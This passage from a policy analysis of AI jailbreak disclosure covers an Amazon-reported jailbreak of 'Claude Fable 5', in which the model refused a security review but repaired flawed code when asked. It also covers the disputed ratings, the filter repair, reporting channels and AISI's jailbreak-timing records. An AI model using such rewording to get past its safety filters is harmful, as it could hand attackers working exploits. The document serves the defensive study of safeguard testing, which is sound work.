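The best outside account of the jailbreak comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic showed her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked, and the researchers turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps.

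Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says it didn't bypass the safeguards. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls. But Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other signatures are not independent evidence of its contents. Amazon told Axios that it doesn't discuss the details of such contacts with governments.

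#### Two ratings of the same finding

Anthropic and the administration disagreed from the start about how severe the finding was. CNAS quotes Anthropic as calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only "verbal evidence". By 30 June, after seeing the report, Anthropic had classified the finding as minor, its lowest category. The administration treated it as a threat to national security. An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as such a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

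The two sides seem to have rated different things. The government was worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic rated what this particular jailbreak gave an attacker. A model can be very dangerous without safeguards even if one jailbreak gives an attacker little.

On the CJS scale, which Anthropic published only after the incident, the jailbreak would probably be CJS-0, since Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do the same things. But the flaws in Amazon's test were all publicly known or deliberately planted, so it isn't surprising that other models found them. The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the method itself wouldn't. The same rewording might have led Fable 5 to find flaws that no other widely available model can find, which its filters are meant to prevent.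 To check this, a tester could use the method on code with undiscovered flaws and compare Fable 5's results with those of weaker models.

With a shared scale, the two sides would have had the same questions to answer, but they would still have lacked the missing evidence and a decision on who had the final say. CNAS therefore proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models and rate the risk before the government chooses a response, which could range from a small repair to a complete shutdown. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic published its comparison with other models 18 days after the shutdown.

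#### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or a figure for related attacks. The new filter also wrongly flags routine coding and debugging requests more often, but the announcement doesn't specify how much more often.

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the requests the filter blocks, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The repair may therefore have done little to limit what an attacker could get in this case, though it would matter more for flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Moussouris had predicted that trying to repair the defence would only make the model worse for defenders, and the extra false alarms partly support her prediction.

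The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He gave no severity rating, so the statement doesn't show whether the government had changed its mind about the jailbreak or was satisfied with the repair.

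### The dispute over reporting channels

Most people who find a jailbreak have far fewer ways to report it than Amazon, which could call the White House. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws of any kind, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

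Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work. It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button has labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but gives no acknowledgement or way to follow up. The form carries a warning that submitting it may not lead to any action. Neither lets a researcher describe a method that works on many requests.

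Anthropic blocked a narrow jailbreak in Fable 5 in under three weeks, which is some evidence against Google's position. But AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol through repeated rounds of repair, and this suggests that deeper weaknesses take longer to fix. Even so, a developer can't start fixing a weakness until it knows about it, so slow repairs are a poor reason to have no reporting channel.

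The risk of leaks is a stronger argument for secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that full prompts and harmful answers should stay confidential. But they warn that confidentiality agreements with no end date can backfire. Some researchers publish jailbreaks on social media instead of signing, and a malicious researcher might sell the method.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that developers grade reports using criteria the researcher can't see. They want developers to publish the criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, a senior manager would have to approve the decision, and the developer would include it in published statistics. A developer that regularly underrated jailbreaks would then damage its reputation. They also want reporting programmes to stay open all year and cover a wide range of harms.

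Anthropic's HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to this than the biology bounties are. It requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic still does the grading, but the draft CJS scale gives researchers published criteria for challenging a rating.

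### Lessons from software security

Software companies had similar arguments decades ago, and the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw agrees with the company when to publish it. In September 2025, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considered how much of this would work for AI safeguards.

According to Professional Security, the NCSC and AISI suggest principles for two kinds of programme. Safeguard bypass bounty programmes reward people for finding jailbreaks, and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes give people a way to report them. The advice draws on the NCSC's guidance for ordinary software flaws and AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan competition. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both bodies see such programmes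 as a way to keep safeguards effective after a model's release.

Retesting is more important for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, change them and show that the flaw has gone. Nobody can trace a jailbreak to a line of code in this way, and it may work only three times in ten. The repair is usually more training or a stricter filter, which lowers the success rate without proving that it is zero.

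Jailbreaks also spread between products more easily, because models from different companies can share a weakness even if they share no code. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than flaws in a single company's product. If a researcher reports one to a single developer, other developers' models stay exposed.

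Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting infrastructure in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. In July 2026, a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, a free system through which anyone can file one report about a general-purpose AI system and send it to everyone who needs it (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A researcher who finds the same jailbreak in four companies' models would no longer have to fill in four different forms.

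One of the recipients is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws between companies since 1988. The university says its experts review each FLARE-AI report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a public identification number, as they do for software. But at its launch FLARE-AI was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. FLARE-AI can't make a developer read a report or fix the flaw.

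Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a fuller clearinghouse. It would verify submitters' identities, accept jailbreaks all year, grade them on one scale with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from developers' contributions, and release statistics on how quickly each company repaired its models.

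This would largely solve the problem of developers grading themselves, but the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also depend financially on the companies whose weaknesses it publishes. Fixed contributions over several years would help, because no company could then cut its payment after a bad report.

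### Whether repeated testing improves defences

If finding and repairing jailbreaks works, skilled teams should need more time to break each new version. AISI has the longest public record of such tests:

| Published | Models | What AISI found |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | All those it tested | Simple attacks worked |
| December 2025 | Two models released six months apart | The time to a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours |
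| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | A universal cyber jailbreak took six hours to develop |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single exchanges took hours, and extending it to long agent tasks took days |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Every round produced universal cyber jailbreaks, some within hours |

The December 2025 result comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, AISI also found that every system could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies.

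The Fable 5 result comes from Anthropic's system card, as summarised by CNAS. It appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement of 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. Both can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, or if Anthropic fixed the weakness before release and counted only jailbreaks of the released version.

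The table appears to show a large improvement up to 2025 and little change since. Better defences are one explanation, but the times also depend on the testers, the subject, the stopping rule and the attacks available.

#### Different testers and new attacks

A team with more skill or better tools will break the same defence faster. AISI's tools have improved, which can't easily explain why its times got longer but could explain why they stopped rising. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS argues that this technique made jailbreaks easier to find again. If defences had stayed the same, it should have shortened the times, so defences may have improved even though the time held steady at six hours.

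#### Narrower domains

The times Davies reported for one model differed 30-fold depending only on the subject. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol results in the table are for cyber requests, so comparing them with results for biology would mix any change over time with the difference between subjects.

#### Different stopping rules

The Fable 5 result shows how much the reported time depends on the stopping rule. AISI could truthfully have reported a time in hours if it had stopped timing when the jailbreak worked in a single exchange, or in days if it had waited until the jailbreak worked in long agent tasks. Requiring answers to eight questions instead of six would also lengthen the time, as would waiting for an expert to confirm each answer.

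#### What the record supports

The December 2025 comparison is the best evidence of better defences. One institute tested two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak them. A change of staff is unlikely to explain that difference by itself, though chance could account for some of it. The later results show that expert teams still succeed, but they come from different models, subjects and stopping rules, so they can't show whether the average defence is getting stronger.

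It is also uncertain how much of any improvement came from outside testing, because companies were spending more on safeguards during the same period. In the month before Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The strongest evidence that outside tests helped is that AISI and CAISI found particular weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which the companies then repaired. The companies' own staff might have found some of these weaknesses later, but an attacker might have found them first.

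A developer could keep old versions of its defences for retesting, to separate the effect of better defences from that of different testers. Suppose one team broke the 2025 version of the cake defence in one hour, and another broke the 2026 version in six. The second team then attacks the 2025 version under the same rules. If it succeeds in 20 minutes, the new defence took this team 18 times as long to break, so the sixfold rise understated the improvement. If it needs five hours, most of the apparent improvement came from the change of team. Half of the second team should attack the old version first and half the new one, because what they learn on one will help with the other.

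A developer may also get better at stopping one particular team. If AISI attacks every version and the developer trains on everything AISI reports, AISI will take longer to break the defences even if another team could still break them as quickly as before. A new team that hasn't read the earlier reports should therefore attack both versions as well. If the time it needs rises as much as AISI's, the developer has repaired more than the weaknesses AISI knows how to find.
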